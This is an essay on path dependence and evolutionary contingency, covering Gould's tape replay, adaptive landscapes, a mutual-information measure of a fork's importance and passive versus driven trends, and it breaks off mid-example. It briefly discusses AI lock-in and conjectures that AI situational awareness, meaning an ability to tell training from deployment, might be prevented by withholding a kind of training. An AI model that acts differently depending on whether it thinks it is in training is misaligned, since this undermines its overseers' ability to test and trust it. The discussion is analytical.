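# Does an early fork settle the long-run outcome? Path dependence, contingency and the evidence from evolution

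## How an early event can settle, or fail to settle, what comes later

A process is path dependent if its later outcomes depend on the route it took, and not only on present conditions. Historians, economists and biologists all study processes that may be path dependent, and they often disagree about particular cases, such as whether a war, a technical standard or an animal body plan came out as it did because of something early that could have gone another way. A fork is a point at which a process could have gone more than one way. Some forks determine what happens long afterwards, while at others the different routes eventually lead to much the same place. It is hard to tell which kind of fork occurred when only one finished history can be observed.

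Biologists have taken the problem further than most because they can test parts of it in experiments. Much of their work goes back to a thought experiment in *Wonderful Life*, a 1989 book by the Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould.

### Rewinding the tape of life

Gould wrote about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of fossil sea animals from the Cambrian, roughly half a billion years ago. Many of these animals had body designs unlike anything alive today, and only a few of their lineages have living descendants. One of the animals, Pikaia, is the earliest known chordate, the group that includes all vertebrates. Gould asked his readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life to that time, erasing everything that has happened since, and letting the tape run again to see whether the result resembled the original at all. He expected a radically different world. He doubted that "anything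 like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again", even in a million replays.

Gould's expectation depended on why so few of the Cambrian animals lasted. The philosopher of biology John Beatty sets out two possible explanations in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006). Perhaps the survivors were much better adapted than the rest, in which case the same animals in the same seas would produce the same survivors every time. Or perhaps the extinction worked like a lottery among animals that were equally well, if differently, adapted. Then Pikaia would die out in some replays, and vertebrates might never evolve. Gould favoured the lottery, which suited his wider attack on the idea of evolution as a ladder of progress.

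Gould drew heavily on the Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris's work on the Burgess fossils, but Conway Morris himself reached the opposite conclusion. He holds that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited" (quoted in Zachary Blount's *Replaying Evolution*, American Scientist, 2017). The main evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages independently arrive at similar outcomes. Conway Morris (2010) argues in *Evolution* that because convergence is ubiquitous, life's history is "remarkably predictable" and evolving lineages have "surprisingly few choices". He thinks that if the ancestors of humans had never evolved large brains, another branch of animals, perhaps dolphins or crows, might have done so instead.

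Gould and Conway Morris disagreed about less than this suggests. Both accepted that accidents and convergence happen. Foote (1998), in *Contingency and Convergence*, a review of Conway Morris's reply to Gould, complained that the dispute confused the contingency of details with the inevitability of general properties. A replay of evolution might well lack *Conus*, a genus of snails that stun their prey with toxins, and still produce predators on the sea floor. Foote proposed a rough measure that could apply to either, which compares how long conditions have favoured a property with how long the property has existed. A long delay before the property appears suggests contingency. By that measure, large, fast, filter-feeding animals look less inevitable than Conway Morris supposed, since whales took so long to appear. Foote's tentative explanation is that mammals can close off the mouth from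 the lungs, an adaptation to suckling, and so can feed open-mouthed at speeds that would drown a reptile. The measure depends on someone's judgement of when conditions were favourable, but it turns a difference of temperament into a claim that could be shown to be wrong.

### Why one peak leaves no trace of the past and many peaks do

Whether replaying evolution would produce the same outcome depends on how chance and selection combine. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, reduce evolution to four basic processes. Mutation, a chance change in DNA, creates new genetic variants, and recombination shuffles variants into new combinations. Genetic drift and natural selection then affect how common those variants become. Drift is random fluctuation in how common a variant is, and it arises because some individuals in any finite population leave more offspring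 by luck. In a simulation that Beatty presents, with populations of 100 and no selection, a gene variant drifted from the same starting frequency to two different outcomes. Natural selection is systematic, because variants that make their carriers likelier to survive and reproduce in a given environment tend to spread each time that environment recurs. But even a useful mutation begins in very few individuals and can vanish if they happen to die.

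Biologists often picture the combined effect of selection, mutation and drift as an adaptive landscape. Each genotype, or full set of gene variants, is a point on a map, one mutation away from its neighbours, and the height at that point is its fitness, meaning its success at surviving and reproducing. Selection pushes a population uphill, while mutation and drift scatter it.

Suppose first that the landscape is smooth and has a single peak. A population that starts anywhere on the slopes will eventually reach the top, and its position there gives no clue to where it began. Beatty makes the same point with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from any point inside the lip. It would have stopped in the same place whatever forks it met on the way down.

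On a rugged landscape, which has several peaks, the order in which mutations arise can decide which peak a population reaches. In an invented example, a population has a fitness of 1.00 and two possible mutations. Mutation A alone raises fitness to 1.05 and mutation B alone raises it to 1.10, but the two together lower it to 0.95. If A happens to arise first and spreads to everyone, any individual that later acquires B drops from 1.05 to 0.95, and selection removes it. To reach the higher peak, the population would first have to lose A and fall back to 1.00. If B arises and spreads first, the population reaches the higher peak, and selection removes any individual that later acquires A. The environment is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends only on which mutation came first, and a biologist who later finds the population carrying A can infer that A did. This is possible because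 of epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.

Real organisms can get stuck in a similar way. Some salamanders fire their tongues at prey in under five milliseconds, using muscles that their ancestors needed to pump air into their lungs. They evolved this ability only after losing their lungs. Chameleons kept their lungs and evolved a different mechanism, which takes about twenty milliseconds. Nautilus' *If the World Began Again, Would Life as We Know It Exist?* (2014) presents the chameleon as being on a lower adaptive peak, where it can survive but which it cannot easily leave.

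The main disagreement is over how long such a trap lasts. Conway Morris told Nautilus that one would be "daft" to deny accidents and that "the question is one of time scales". Given enough time and enough mutating genomes, he expects lineages to reach the best solutions anyway. He has a point, because drift can carry a small population down through a shallow valley, and a change in the environment can turn a hill into a valley. Blount and colleagues add that real landscapes have far too many dimensions for anyone to map the possible paths, so what looks like a valley on a drawing may have a way round it. But as Orgogozo (2015) points out in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, lineages converging on a nearby peak over a short period does not imply that they will reach the highest peak over a longer one. Ruggedness is therefore a reason why an early event could have lasting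 effects, but it does not establish that any particular event did.

### Two questions inside one thought experiment

Gould described his thought experiment of replaying the tape of life in two ways that do not match, as Beatty noticed. In some passages the tape is replayed "from an identical starting point". Elsewhere Gould wrote "Alter any early event, ever so slightly", and said that evolution would then cascade into a different channel. The identical-start question is whether the same beginning, in the same environment, can lead to different ends, while the altered-start question is whether even a slightly different beginning leads to a different end.

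Beatty calls the two features unpredictability and causal dependence, and a process can have either without the other. A weekly lottery is unpredictable because identical starts give different results, but last week's numbers have no influence on this week's. A marble released above two neighbouring bowls is predictable, since from a given point it always rolls into the same bowl. Which bowl it reaches, however, depends on which side of the ridge it starts. Beatty illustrates causal dependence with whales and fish. Neither has legs, for good adaptive reasons, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still carry rudimentary pelvises that selection has not wholly removed. He also describes a combined sense of contingency, familiar from the philosophy of history, in which the earlier state was necessary (or nearly so) for the outcome but not sufficient.

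Gould's readers disagree about whether he meant replaying evolution from the same start or from an altered one. Blount and colleagues think he mostly meant altered starts. Beatty disagrees in a later essay, also called *Replaying Life's Tape*, and he has the better case on the Burgess animals. Gould wrote that his key replay "begins with the Burgess fauna intact". If he had wanted an altered start, he would have removed Pikaia and watched what followed. That experiment could not show whether Pikaia survived by luck, which was what Gould was arguing about.

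Beatty connects the identical-start version with real indeterminism, the view that the state of the world at one moment does not fix the next. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, see no need to decide whether that view is true. A coin toss is random for practical purposes even if many tiny physical influences determine each throw. A mutation is random in the same way, since an ultraviolet photon may have caused it, but nobody could have known that the photon would strike there. For testing, two starts are identical when they are alike in everything an experimenter can control.

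The philosopher Eric Desjardins addressed the two questions together. His doctoral thesis, *Historicity in biology* (2009), began from the idea that historical processes retain information from the past, which requires outcomes that can diverge and a causal link between past and outcome. By 2011 he had stated three conditions, which Ereshefsky and Turner report: there must be more than one possible past state, there must be more than one possible outcome, and the probability of a given outcome must depend on which of the possible pasts occurred. Blount and colleagues conclude that Gould's two notions are both aspects of path dependence. In each, the outcome is sensitive to a difference, whether it was present at the start or arose by chance along the way.

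Within this broad notion, Desjardins distinguishes dependence on an initial condition from path dependence proper. Ereshefsky (2014), in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, illustrates the first with a man exposed to radiation at Chernobyl, whose chance of dying from it depends largely on the dose he received. In path dependence proper, the events that follow and their order also matter, as with mutations A and B above. Earlier events affect later ones through what they leave behind, in this case a genome in which one mutation helps and another now harms.

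A little arithmetic shows what it takes for a fork to matter. Ereshefsky and Turner imagine a process that may go to B1 or B2, and from B1 may go on to an outcome C1. If each of those two steps has a probability of 0.5, then C1 has a probability of 0.25. Lower the chance of B1 to 0.2 and the chance of C1 falls to 0.1. In their tree, however, C1 lies only beyond B1. Suppose that B2 could lead to it as well. Then

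P(C1) = P(B1) × P(C1 given B1) + P(B2) × P(C1 given B2).

If a later outcome C1 has a probability of 0.5 after either branch of the fork, B1 or B2, then its overall probability is 0.5 whatever the odds of each branch. The outcome is uncertain, but it doesn't depend on which branch was taken. The gap between the two conditional probabilities measures how much the outcome depends on the fork. Gould's position amounts to saying that this gap is large for most outcomes worth naming, and Conway Morris's that it is close to zero. An outcome with a probability of 0.95 after B1 and 0.80 after B2 depends on history to some extent, though it is a safe prediction either way.

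### What it means for an outcome to be locked in

People who worry about the distant future often speak of lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, so that far fewer possibilities still have more than a trivial probability. Human extinction is one of its examples.

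Finnveden and his co-authors use uncertainty to mean the odds that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations similar to ours, with the weather and other practically unpredictable things still treated as random. If uncertainty were simply ignorance, a historian could lock in the future just by learning more. In terms of Gould's tape, lock-in has occurred if replays from before the event end in many different ways, while nearly all replays from after it end alike.

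Defining lock-in as a loss of uncertainty about the outcome is a better guide to whether a fork mattered than defining it as a state that cannot be left, though the second definition may seem more natural. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) comes close to the second when it describes key aspects of a civilisation's future that are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and his co-authors object that one must then say who is supposed to be able to make the change and what options they have. That is awkward where a society contains beings whom someone created to dislike certain changes, since they could in a sense alter course but never will. The second definition also includes cases where no early event affected the outcome. If there is only one bowl, the marble cannot leave once it reaches the bottom, but it was going there all along. The first definition excludes this case because the marble's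 destination was never uncertain.

This definition of lock-in, as its authors admit, does not distinguish a society that rashly fixed its first idea of a good world from one that thought for a very long time and remains open to argument but is now unlikely to change its mind. Lock-in in this sense is neither good nor bad in itself.

The possible views about the far future resemble those about evolution. Early events may make little difference to the outcome, because humanity is almost certain to die out within a million years, or competition will push all intelligent life toward maximal reproduction, or moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal. Alternatively, nothing may ever settle, so that the next thousand years are always unpredictable. Finnveden and his co-authors defend a third possibility, that society could become stable in many different forms and that early events would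 decide which. Their argument depends on the claim that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make such stability feasible.

The tests of a claim that a fork mattered have a natural order, because an early mistake spoils the later steps. The first step is to specify which outcome is supposed to depend on which fork, since a fork may affect whether a particular snail species evolves but not whether some predator does. The next is to check for illusions of hindsight, which can make a meandering history look like a march toward its end. If the claim survives, it needs a mechanism that explains why the early difference persisted when it might have faded. Only then is it worth rerunning the process where possible, trying the routes it did not take, and comparing separate cases that faced the same problem. Events that happened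 only once come after these, because they allow no such comparison and are easy to over-read. Human history offers fewer controls than a laboratory does, and a choice whose effects are supposed to last for millions of years offers none, so claims about either must rely heavily on evidence from cases that could be checked.

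## Saying exactly which outcome is supposed to depend on which fork

About 66 million years ago an asteroid hit the Earth, all the dinosaurs except the birds died out, and mammals spread into the niches the dinosaurs had left. People often conclude that humanity exists because of the asteroid. That claim is neither true nor false until whoever makes it has specified four things. The first is the outcome, since "humanity" might mean a species or a way of life. The second is the grain, or how finely the claim describes that outcome. The third is the fork, here the asteroid's arrival, and the fourth is the range of alternatives at the fork, such as a clean miss or a smaller asteroid. Changing any of the four can reverse the answer even when the evidence stays the same.

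### One asteroid at three grains

In this example, the fork is a hit or a miss, and we can describe the later outcome at three levels of detail. The most specific is *Homo sapiens*. A broader one is some primate that lives by making tools, and the broadest is any species that does so, whatever its ancestors. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the figures below are invented.

| Outcome | Probability after a hit | Probability after a miss |
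|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.000001 | 0 |
| A tool-making primate | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Any tool-making species | 0.30 | 0.25 |

On these figures, *Homo sapiens* could not have evolved without the impact, but was still very unlikely after it, because many later accidents also had to go the right way. The impact makes a tool-making primate twenty times as likely. It hardly changes the probability of a tool-making species of any descent, because some descendant of the dinosaurs might have made tools instead. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the asteroid "decided" things, if they had different rows in mind.

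The philosopher T. Y. William Wong turned this into a general scheme in *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies* (2019). In Wong's scheme, a contingency claim needs a subject, a modal range and a degree of strength. The subject is whatever is supposed to be contingent, described at a stated level of detail. The modal range is the set of evolutionary scenarios, actual or possible, across which the subject might or might not recur. A peregrine falcon can fly, has wings, and has pointed, stiff-feathered wings, but only the last of these traits is a good candidate for having evolved just once. It also matters whether the subject is a species or a trait. The platypus may be unique as a species, but its egg-laying is not unique among mammals, since echidnas lay eggs too.

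No single grain is correct, and Wong lets the choice depend on the investigator's interests. But the evidence must have the same grain as the claim. Many animals have some way of avoiding predators, fewer use camouflage, and fewer still have any particular colour pattern. Evidence that one pattern evolved only once therefore doesn't show whether camouflage would evolve again.

It is easy to switch between a specific outcome and a general one midway through an argument without noticing. The subtitle of Conway Morris's 2003 book *Life's Solution* refers to "Inevitable Humans", but the large brains of dolphins and crows could at most show that clever animals of some kind were likely. Readers who share Gould's doubts that *Homo sapiens* was bound to evolve make the reverse mistake if they infer that intelligence was a fluke.

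Scores for whole regions also have this problem. Wong imagines researchers who make 100 observations in South America, 64 of forms that evolved once and 36 of forms that evolved repeatedly. If the observations are independent and carry equal weight, the best-supported estimate of the degree of contingency there is 0.64. But if the researchers described the same organisms more coarsely, some of the 64 would count as repeated evolution and the score would fall.

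### Which alternatives to allow

The range of alternatives can be too wide or too narrow. A claim that covers other laws of nature is close to untestable, because nobody can observe how life evolves under them. But if the only alternatives are trivially different from what happened, almost any event looks unimportant. The dinosaurs would still have died out if the asteroid had hit a second later, but it would be absurd to conclude that their extinction didn't depend on the asteroid.

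The range also has a starting date, and Wong reads Gould as holding two views that conflict only if we ignore that date. Gould described how crustaceans repeatedly evolved feeding limbs from the same developmental precursors, but he also thought that such precursors could easily have been different. He could therefore expect evolution to repeat itself in replays that begin once the precursors exist, and to diverge in replays that begin earlier. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij similarly accepts contingency for early periods such as the Cambrian and rejects it for later ones.

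### Contingency as a probability

A claim specified in this way can be quantified. Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, calls an outcome contingent within a modal range if its objective probability in that range is above 0 and below 1. The lower the probability, the more contingent the outcome. "Objective" means that the probability depends on how evolution works and what has already happened, not on how much biologists know.

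An outcome's probability can change as events unfold. In Wong's worked example, three steps with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 lead to an outcome. The probability of that outcome is 0.072 at the start, 0.18 after the first step and 0.6 after the second.

Wong mainly disputes the assumption that an outcome could easily have failed to happen if it depended on an earlier event. If every train from London to Paris must pass through Lille, a passenger's arrival in Paris depends completely on reaching Lille, but nearly everyone arrives if the trains are reliable. RNA, a molecule related to DNA, may be a biological example. Life might have been very different if RNA had been built from other chemical bases. But some chemists have found that formamide, a compound plentiful on the early Earth, tends to produce the four bases that RNA has. If they are right, life depended on something that was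 likely anyway.

Counterfactual robustness, or how well an outcome survives changes in what came before it, is different from trajectory propensity, or how likely the process was to take a given route. Wong illustrates the difference with a marble that could roll into either of two wells, dropped by a right-handed person who nearly always releases it on the right.

Wong's definition counts an outcome as contingent if it has a probability of 0.5 after either branch, even though the fork made no difference to it. Desjardins's conditions for path dependence exclude this case. Wong acknowledges the difference and sees no reason to prefer either account. But Desjardins's account is the better guide to whether an early fork settled a later outcome, because it compares the branches.

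### Measuring a fork in bits

Information theory offers a measure that takes account of both the difference between the branches and the odds of each branch. It starts from Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome that either happens, with probability p, or does not,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when the result is certain. The value of a fork is the average amount by which learning the branch reduces this uncertainty, a quantity known as mutual information:

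I = H(p) − [P(B1) × H(p₁) + P(B2) × H(p₂)].

Here p is the overall probability of the outcome, and p₁ and p₂ are its probabilities after branches B1 and B2.

Suppose a fork has two equally likely branches, and an outcome has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The outcome's overall probability is 0.5, so its entropy before the fork is 1 bit. After either branch, the entropy is H(0.9) = H(0.1) = 0.469 bits. Knowing which branch was taken therefore reduces uncertainty about the outcome by 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits.

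Now suppose the outcome has probability 0.9 after one branch and 0.8 after the other. Its overall probability is 0.85, and H(0.85) = 0.610 bits. The entropies after the two branches are 0.469 and 0.722 bits, which average 0.595. Knowing which branch was taken therefore reduces uncertainty about the outcome by about 0.014 bits, less than a thirtieth as much as before.

The value also depends on how likely the process is to take each branch. If the first pair of probabilities stays at 0.9 and 0.1 but the process takes the first branch 99 times in 100, the value falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.025. As with the right-handed marble dropper, taking the other branch would change a great deal, but the process rarely takes it.

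If a hit and a miss were equally likely, then under the invented figures for the asteroid, learning which happened would give about 0.08 bits of information about whether a tool-making primate evolved, 0.002 bits about whether any tool-making species did, and about half a millionth of a bit about whether *Homo sapiens* did. The last figure is so small, even though *Homo sapiens* could not have evolved without the hit, because the species would almost certainly have failed to appear either way, which leaves very little uncertainty to remove. Bits also don't measure importance. Raising a civilisation's chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth a lot of effort, however few bits the difference comes to.

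Wong's *Sources of evolutionary contingency* also uses entropy, but applies it to the processes that might make evolution contingent. A process that spreads its results evenly over many possibilities has high entropy and is a strong source of contingency, while one biased towards a few results is a weak source. Wong's doctoral thesis, *A Study of Evolutionary Contingency* (2019), concludes that mass extinctions and some forms of drift are strong sources, but that random mutation is not, because physical causes make some mutations much more likely than others.

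This kind of entropy measures how open a fork is, but a fork's importance also depends on whether its branches lead to different outcomes. A process could scatter populations evenly among a hundred states that all lead to the same outcome. Wong suggests in a note that entropy could also measure the strength of path dependence in Desjardins's sense, but it can't. Suppose a fork has two equally likely branches. An outcome with a probability of 0.9 after one branch and 0.1 after the other has an overall entropy of 1 bit, and so does an outcome with a probability of 0.5 after both. Knowing which branch was taken reduces the uncertainty by 0.53 bits in the first case and not at all in the second.

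### Naming the source of the contingency

Some arguments depend on what happened at the fork, which none of these numbers identifies. The philosophers McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, call an account source-independent if it requires only that the outcome could have been different in the relevant way. A source-dependent account also names the pattern that is contingent and the process that made it so.

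The distinction matters because Gould wanted to show that natural selection within populations cannot explain the large-scale history of life. Showing that this history is contingent would not be enough, since natural selection itself produces contingency. He needed contingency from another source. Three-colour vision, for instance, may have spread among primates because it helped them pick out ripe fruit from leaves. It could have spread for that reason only if it was heritable and the animals were already eating fruit when it appeared. The order of events matters here, but the explanation uses only the ordinary theory of selection.

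Naming the pattern and the process can also show whether two people disagree. Beatty treats mutation as a source of contingency and, following Gould, leaves out drift. The philosopher Derek Turner looks instead to species sorting, in which species survive or vanish regardless of how well adapted they are. McConwell and Currie argue that if Beatty means change within populations and Turner means the history of groups of species, their claims don't conflict. If both mean the same pattern, they have an empirical dispute about which process affected it more.

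McConwell and Currie's own test case is the quokka, a small Australian marsupial that, like humans, appears to see in three colours. The two lineages have converged on three-colour vision, but they may not have converged on the pigments behind it, since at least one other marsupial with three-colour vision seems to use a different range of pigments from ours. The lineages also faced different problems, because quokkas eat grass, shrubs and leaves, and nothing suggests that their ancestors lived on fruit. But they share much of the mammalian machinery for building an eye, so McConwell and Currie count this convergence in Gould's favour, as repetition that an inherited resource made possible. They add that cuttlefish, which have excellent eyes and camouflage themselves very well, seem to be colour-blind, perhaps because they never inherited what colour vision requires. This explanation assumes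 that cuttlefish would benefit from seeing colour, and McConwell and Currie admit that one trait cannot settle the larger argument.

### Contingent on what?

The quokka's eyes suggest that convergence and contingency are compatible. A feature can evolve repeatedly in lineages that have some enabling feature, and never in lineages without it. Wong uses the philosopher Kim Sterelny's term "conditional inevitability" for outcomes that follow once a condition is in place.

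It is more useful to ask what a feature is contingent on than whether it is contingent. Plants have evolved into trees many times, but every tree is a vascular plant, with tissues that carry water and sugars up and down the stem. Vascular plants seem to have arisen only once, more than 400 million years ago, so trees look close to inevitable only once vascular plants exist. Similarly, sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs all inherited a backbone and evolved much the same shape, while squid and lobsters, which have no backbone, took other forms.

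The answer depends on how narrowly we define "tree". If any tall, long-lived woody plant counts, the enabling feature is vascular tissue. If a tree must also lay down rings of wood, as oaks and pines do but tree ferns do not, the enabling group among living plants is the seed plants, a later and smaller group.

This reasoning leaves open whether the earlier step was itself a matter of luck. Trees require vascular tissue, but that doesn't show that vascular tissue was a lucky accident, just as the stop at Lille doesn't show that passengers were lucky to reach Paris. Even if a feature evolved only once, that is weak evidence of luck, because the first lineage to acquire it may have prevented others from acquiring it later.

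The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a similar contrast between contingent AI disasters, which depend on a particular turn of events, such as which group first builds a superintelligence, and convergent ones, which happen on almost every path. He would still call a disaster convergent if the only way to avoid it were for an international coalition to shut down all the largest AI projects for years. In Wong's terms, he has restricted the modal range to futures in which humanity is about as competent as it has usually been. Someone who allowed more unusual responses could accept all his facts and call the same disaster contingent.

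Working out what a convergent danger is contingent on might also show where to intervene. Stopping the spread of vascular plants, for example, would have been a better way to prevent trees than uprooting each tall plant as it appeared. Situational awareness, an AI system's ability to tell whether it is in training or in use and to reason about itself, might arise in many systems. It may depend on the system learning from the results of its own actions. If so, developers could withhold that kind of training instead of trying to catch every system that becomes aware. That dependence is a conjecture, however, and withholding the training would mean giving up a method developers already rely on to train AI agents.

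## Checking whether apparent progress is an illusion of hindsight

People usually argue about a fork after they know the outcome. They trace a route back from the survivors, and every step on it looks like preparation for the ending. The branches that died out are easy to overlook, so a history can seem directed toward its outcome when it wasn't. Gould spent much of his career looking for this mistake in accounts of evolution, including those by scientists.

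### How extinction turns a bush into a ladder

Gould objected in particular to picturing evolution as a ladder, which arranges living things in single file from primitive to advanced, or as a cone, in which life begins with a few simple forms and steadily gives rise to more and better kinds of animal. In *Full House* (1996), he found the ladder in all the best-known series of paintings of prehistoric life. Invertebrates almost disappear from the scenes once fish evolve, and fish disappear once vertebrates reach the land. Yet teleosts, the main group of bony fish, make up nearly half of all living vertebrate species.

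The horse is the most famous example of evolution drawn as a ladder. In 1876 the palaeontologist Othniel Marsh drew a chart for Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender. It ran from a small animal with four toes on each front foot and three on each hind foot to the modern horse, with a single toe on each foot and tall grinding teeth. Later versions added the growth in body size. Gould accepted that the earliest horse, *Hyracotherium*, leads to the living genus *Equus*, and that toes, teeth and size all changed along the way. But the chart shows only one lineage among many. About 15 million years ago, sixteen species of grazing horse lived in North America at once. The number of species held steady for some 7 million years, then fell, and eventually every native horse in the Americas died out. Even the steps that looked like smooth transformations were often branchings. *Miohippus*,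 supposedly the next step after *Mesohippus*, split off from it, and the two then lived side by side for at least 4 million years.

One way to check for the illusion is to imagine a different survivor. Gould chose *Nannippus*, a slender dwarf horse that lasted about 8 million years and died out only about 2 million years ago. It wasn't much bigger than *Hyracotherium* and still had three toes on each foot. If *Nannippus* had survived and *Equus* had not, nobody would tell a story about horses growing large and losing all but one toe. The trend towards taller teeth would remain, because *Nannippus* had the tallest teeth for its size of any known horse. So tooth height looks like a tendency of the whole group, while much of the rest of the story depends on which lineage survived. Gould conceded that the familiar changes became more common across the horse family, but they were far from universal.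 Of the 24 pairs of ancestor and descendant species that the horse specialist Bruce MacFadden could identify, five showed a decrease in size.

The choice of examples adds a second bias, because a lineage is easy to draw as a ladder only when extinction has removed nearly all its other branches. Antelopes, bats and rodents are the great successes among mammals, but each group has too many living branches for anyone to draw a single line to its present state. The standard illustrations of progress therefore come from groups in decline, which Gould called "life's little joke". He added that humans are also the only surviving species of a lineage that once had more.

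### How an average can rise when nothing pushes it up

Looking at every branch of an evolutionary tree removes the illusion of steady progress along a single line, but the average or maximum value of a trait sometimes does rise across a whole group. Gould argued in *Full House* that this can happen without anything favouring the increase, simply because the group started next to a limit.

Imagine a large crowd of walkers who all start at zero. Each moves one step up or one step down at random, with equal chances, except that a walker at zero can only step up. After n steps, the average position is approximately

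√(2n/π),

which is about 8 after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. The average has risen tenfold, and the walkers furthest out have gone much further, but the commonest single position is 2 at both times. Nothing pulls anyone upwards. The walkers spread out, and the floor stops them from spreading downwards. If each step instead had a 55 per cent chance of being upward, the average after 10,000 steps would be about 1,000, and practically nobody would still be near the floor.

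A passive trend is a rise caused by spreading away from a lower limit. Gould argued that the growing complexity of life's most complex organisms is such a trend. Life had to begin close to the simplest possible form, a limit he called the left wall, because chemistry could not have directly produced anything as complex as a lion. Bacteria have stayed near that wall ever since and are still the most common kind of organism. A few lineages became more complex, which raised the maximum. The maximum could have risen even if most lineages tended slightly towards simplicity, as many parasites do when they lose organs they no longer need, because it takes only one lineage becoming more complex than any before it to set a new maximum.

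The walk is an imperfect model of this history. Position 2 remains the most common, but its share of the walkers falls from about 16 per cent after 100 steps to 1.6 per cent after 10,000. Random spreading alone therefore reduces the number of walkers near the wall, but bacteria have not declined in this way. Gould's account also needs the number of lineages to grow, or selection to keep many simple organisms simple. A passive trend can involve a great deal of natural selection, as long as it doesn't push most lineages in the same direction.

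Gould's best small-scale example was the planktonic foraminifera, single-celled sea organisms with shells. They diversified three times, once after they first arose and once after each of two mass extinctions, and each time their maximum and average sizes rose. Palaeontologists treated this as a model case of Cope's rule, the claim that lineages tend to evolve larger bodies. When Gould plotted 377 species, he found that small ones persisted throughout and that the most common size class hardly changed. The lower limit on size was partly a laboratory artefact. Researchers wash sediment through sieves, the finest usually with a 150-micrometre mesh, and lose anything smaller. Anthony Arnold and colleagues later used data on 342 species to show that new species were as likely to be smaller than their immediate ancestors as larger.

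### Telling a passive trend from a driven one

The palaeobiologist Dan McShea calls a trend driven if most lineages in a group tend to change in the same direction. The average can rise in the same way in driven and passive trends, so he proposed three tests based on other features of the group.

| What to examine | Passive trend | Driven trend |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest values in the group | Stay about the same | Rise, or become rarer |
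| Descendants compared with their ancestors | Increases and decreases equally common | Increases more common |
| The spread of values in subgroups that began far from the limit | Roughly symmetrical | Stretched towards high values |

Comparing ancestors with descendants is the most direct test, but the fossil record often doesn't show which species gave rise to which. The lowest values of size or complexity are easier to find but less conclusive, since a few species may stay small or simple even when most are under pressure to change. Lineages that began well away from the lower limit are also important to check, because a lineage at the limit can only go up, so an increase there fits either explanation.

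McShea applied the tests to backbones, measuring complexity by how much the vertebrae in one spine differ from each other. The first fish had nearly identical vertebrae, so they were almost exactly at the lower limit. Mammals' vertebrae vary much more. But within five groups of mammals (cud-chewers, squirrels, pangolins, whales and camels), he found no tendency towards greater complexity. Of 90 comparisons between ancestors and descendants, thirteen showed a significant decrease, nine showed a significant increase, and the rest showed no significant change. George Boyajian and Tim Lutz got a similar result for ammonites, extinct relatives of the nautilus whose shells have seams ranging from nearly straight to extremely intricate. Across 615 genera, descendants showed no bias towards more intricate seams, and genera with intricate seams lasted no longer than the rest.

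These studies count against a general drive towards complexity, although each measured only one kind of complexity and could have missed a weak bias. The evidence on body size is more mixed. John Alroy found that North American fossil mammals were on average 9 per cent larger than their ancestors, according to *Body Size Evolution in Extant Oryzomyini Rodents*. That trend looks driven, and ten such steps would more than double a lineage's size. By contrast, *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations* reports no directional trend in turtles and describes such trends as rare among vertebrates, with mammals and pterosaurs as exceptions. Gould was willing to bet that most cases of Cope's rule would turn out to be passive. He may have been right about most of them, but the mammal evidence is a reason to test each case separately.

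### Why marine animals became larger

In the largest test of Cope's rule, Heim and colleagues (*Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals*, 2015) examined 17,208 genera of marine animals from the past 542 million years. They found that average body volume had increased 150-fold since the Cambrian. The maximum had increased more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum had fallen by less than a factor of ten.

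The increase in body size looks passive on McShea's first test, because the smallest animals did not get bigger. But Heim and colleagues found that neutral drift, in which sizes start small and then change without bias, could not account for the pattern. They also did not find that widespread selection for larger bodies within populations was the main cause. Most of the increase arose because some classes, large groups such as mammals and bony fish, produced many more genera than others, and those classes tended to have larger bodies.

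Suppose, for example, that one class has 90 genera with a body size of 1 and another has 10 genera with a body size of 100. The average size is 10.9. If the first class later has 100 genera and the second has 300, the average rises to about 75, although no genus has changed size. A biologist who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that large bodies were an advantage to individual animals everywhere.

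*Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* points out that the study could not include many of the tiniest animals, which live between grains of sediment. Their absence makes the minimum size unreliable and probably inflates the average, but it does not affect the enormous rise in the maximum.

It is also unclear why the larger-bodied classes diversified more. Members of the team suggested in The Christian Science Monitor's *When it comes to evolution, bigger really is better* that larger size favours diversification. But those classes may have diversified because of some other trait they happened to have. In that case, a history in which other classes flourished might not have produced larger animals. Ruling out neutral drift shows that the increase had a cause beyond random spreading, but that cause could have depended on an earlier fork.

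### Two ways for bodies to become more complex

*Evolutionary path dependence of semantic complexity* (Butterworth, Rogers and Wills, 2026) combines driven and undirected change in the same simulated lineage. Its imaginary animal has five pairs of legs and three jobs: moving, gathering food and eating. Each pair has a fixed budget of ability to divide among the jobs. One good pair is enough for gathering, but moving and eating depend on the average of all five. The animal's fitness is its score on whichever job it does worst.

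At first, all the legs must be identical, so the animal does best by dividing every pair's budget equally, which gives a fitness of 0.333. Then a mutation lets the front pair evolve separately. If the front pair takes over the gathering, the other four pairs can concentrate on moving and eating, and fitness reaches 0.455, the highest possible in the model. But selection can also lead to the four rear pairs gathering while the front pair moves and eats, which raises fitness only to 0.357. To switch to the better arrangement, the lineage would have to pass through forms less fit than either.

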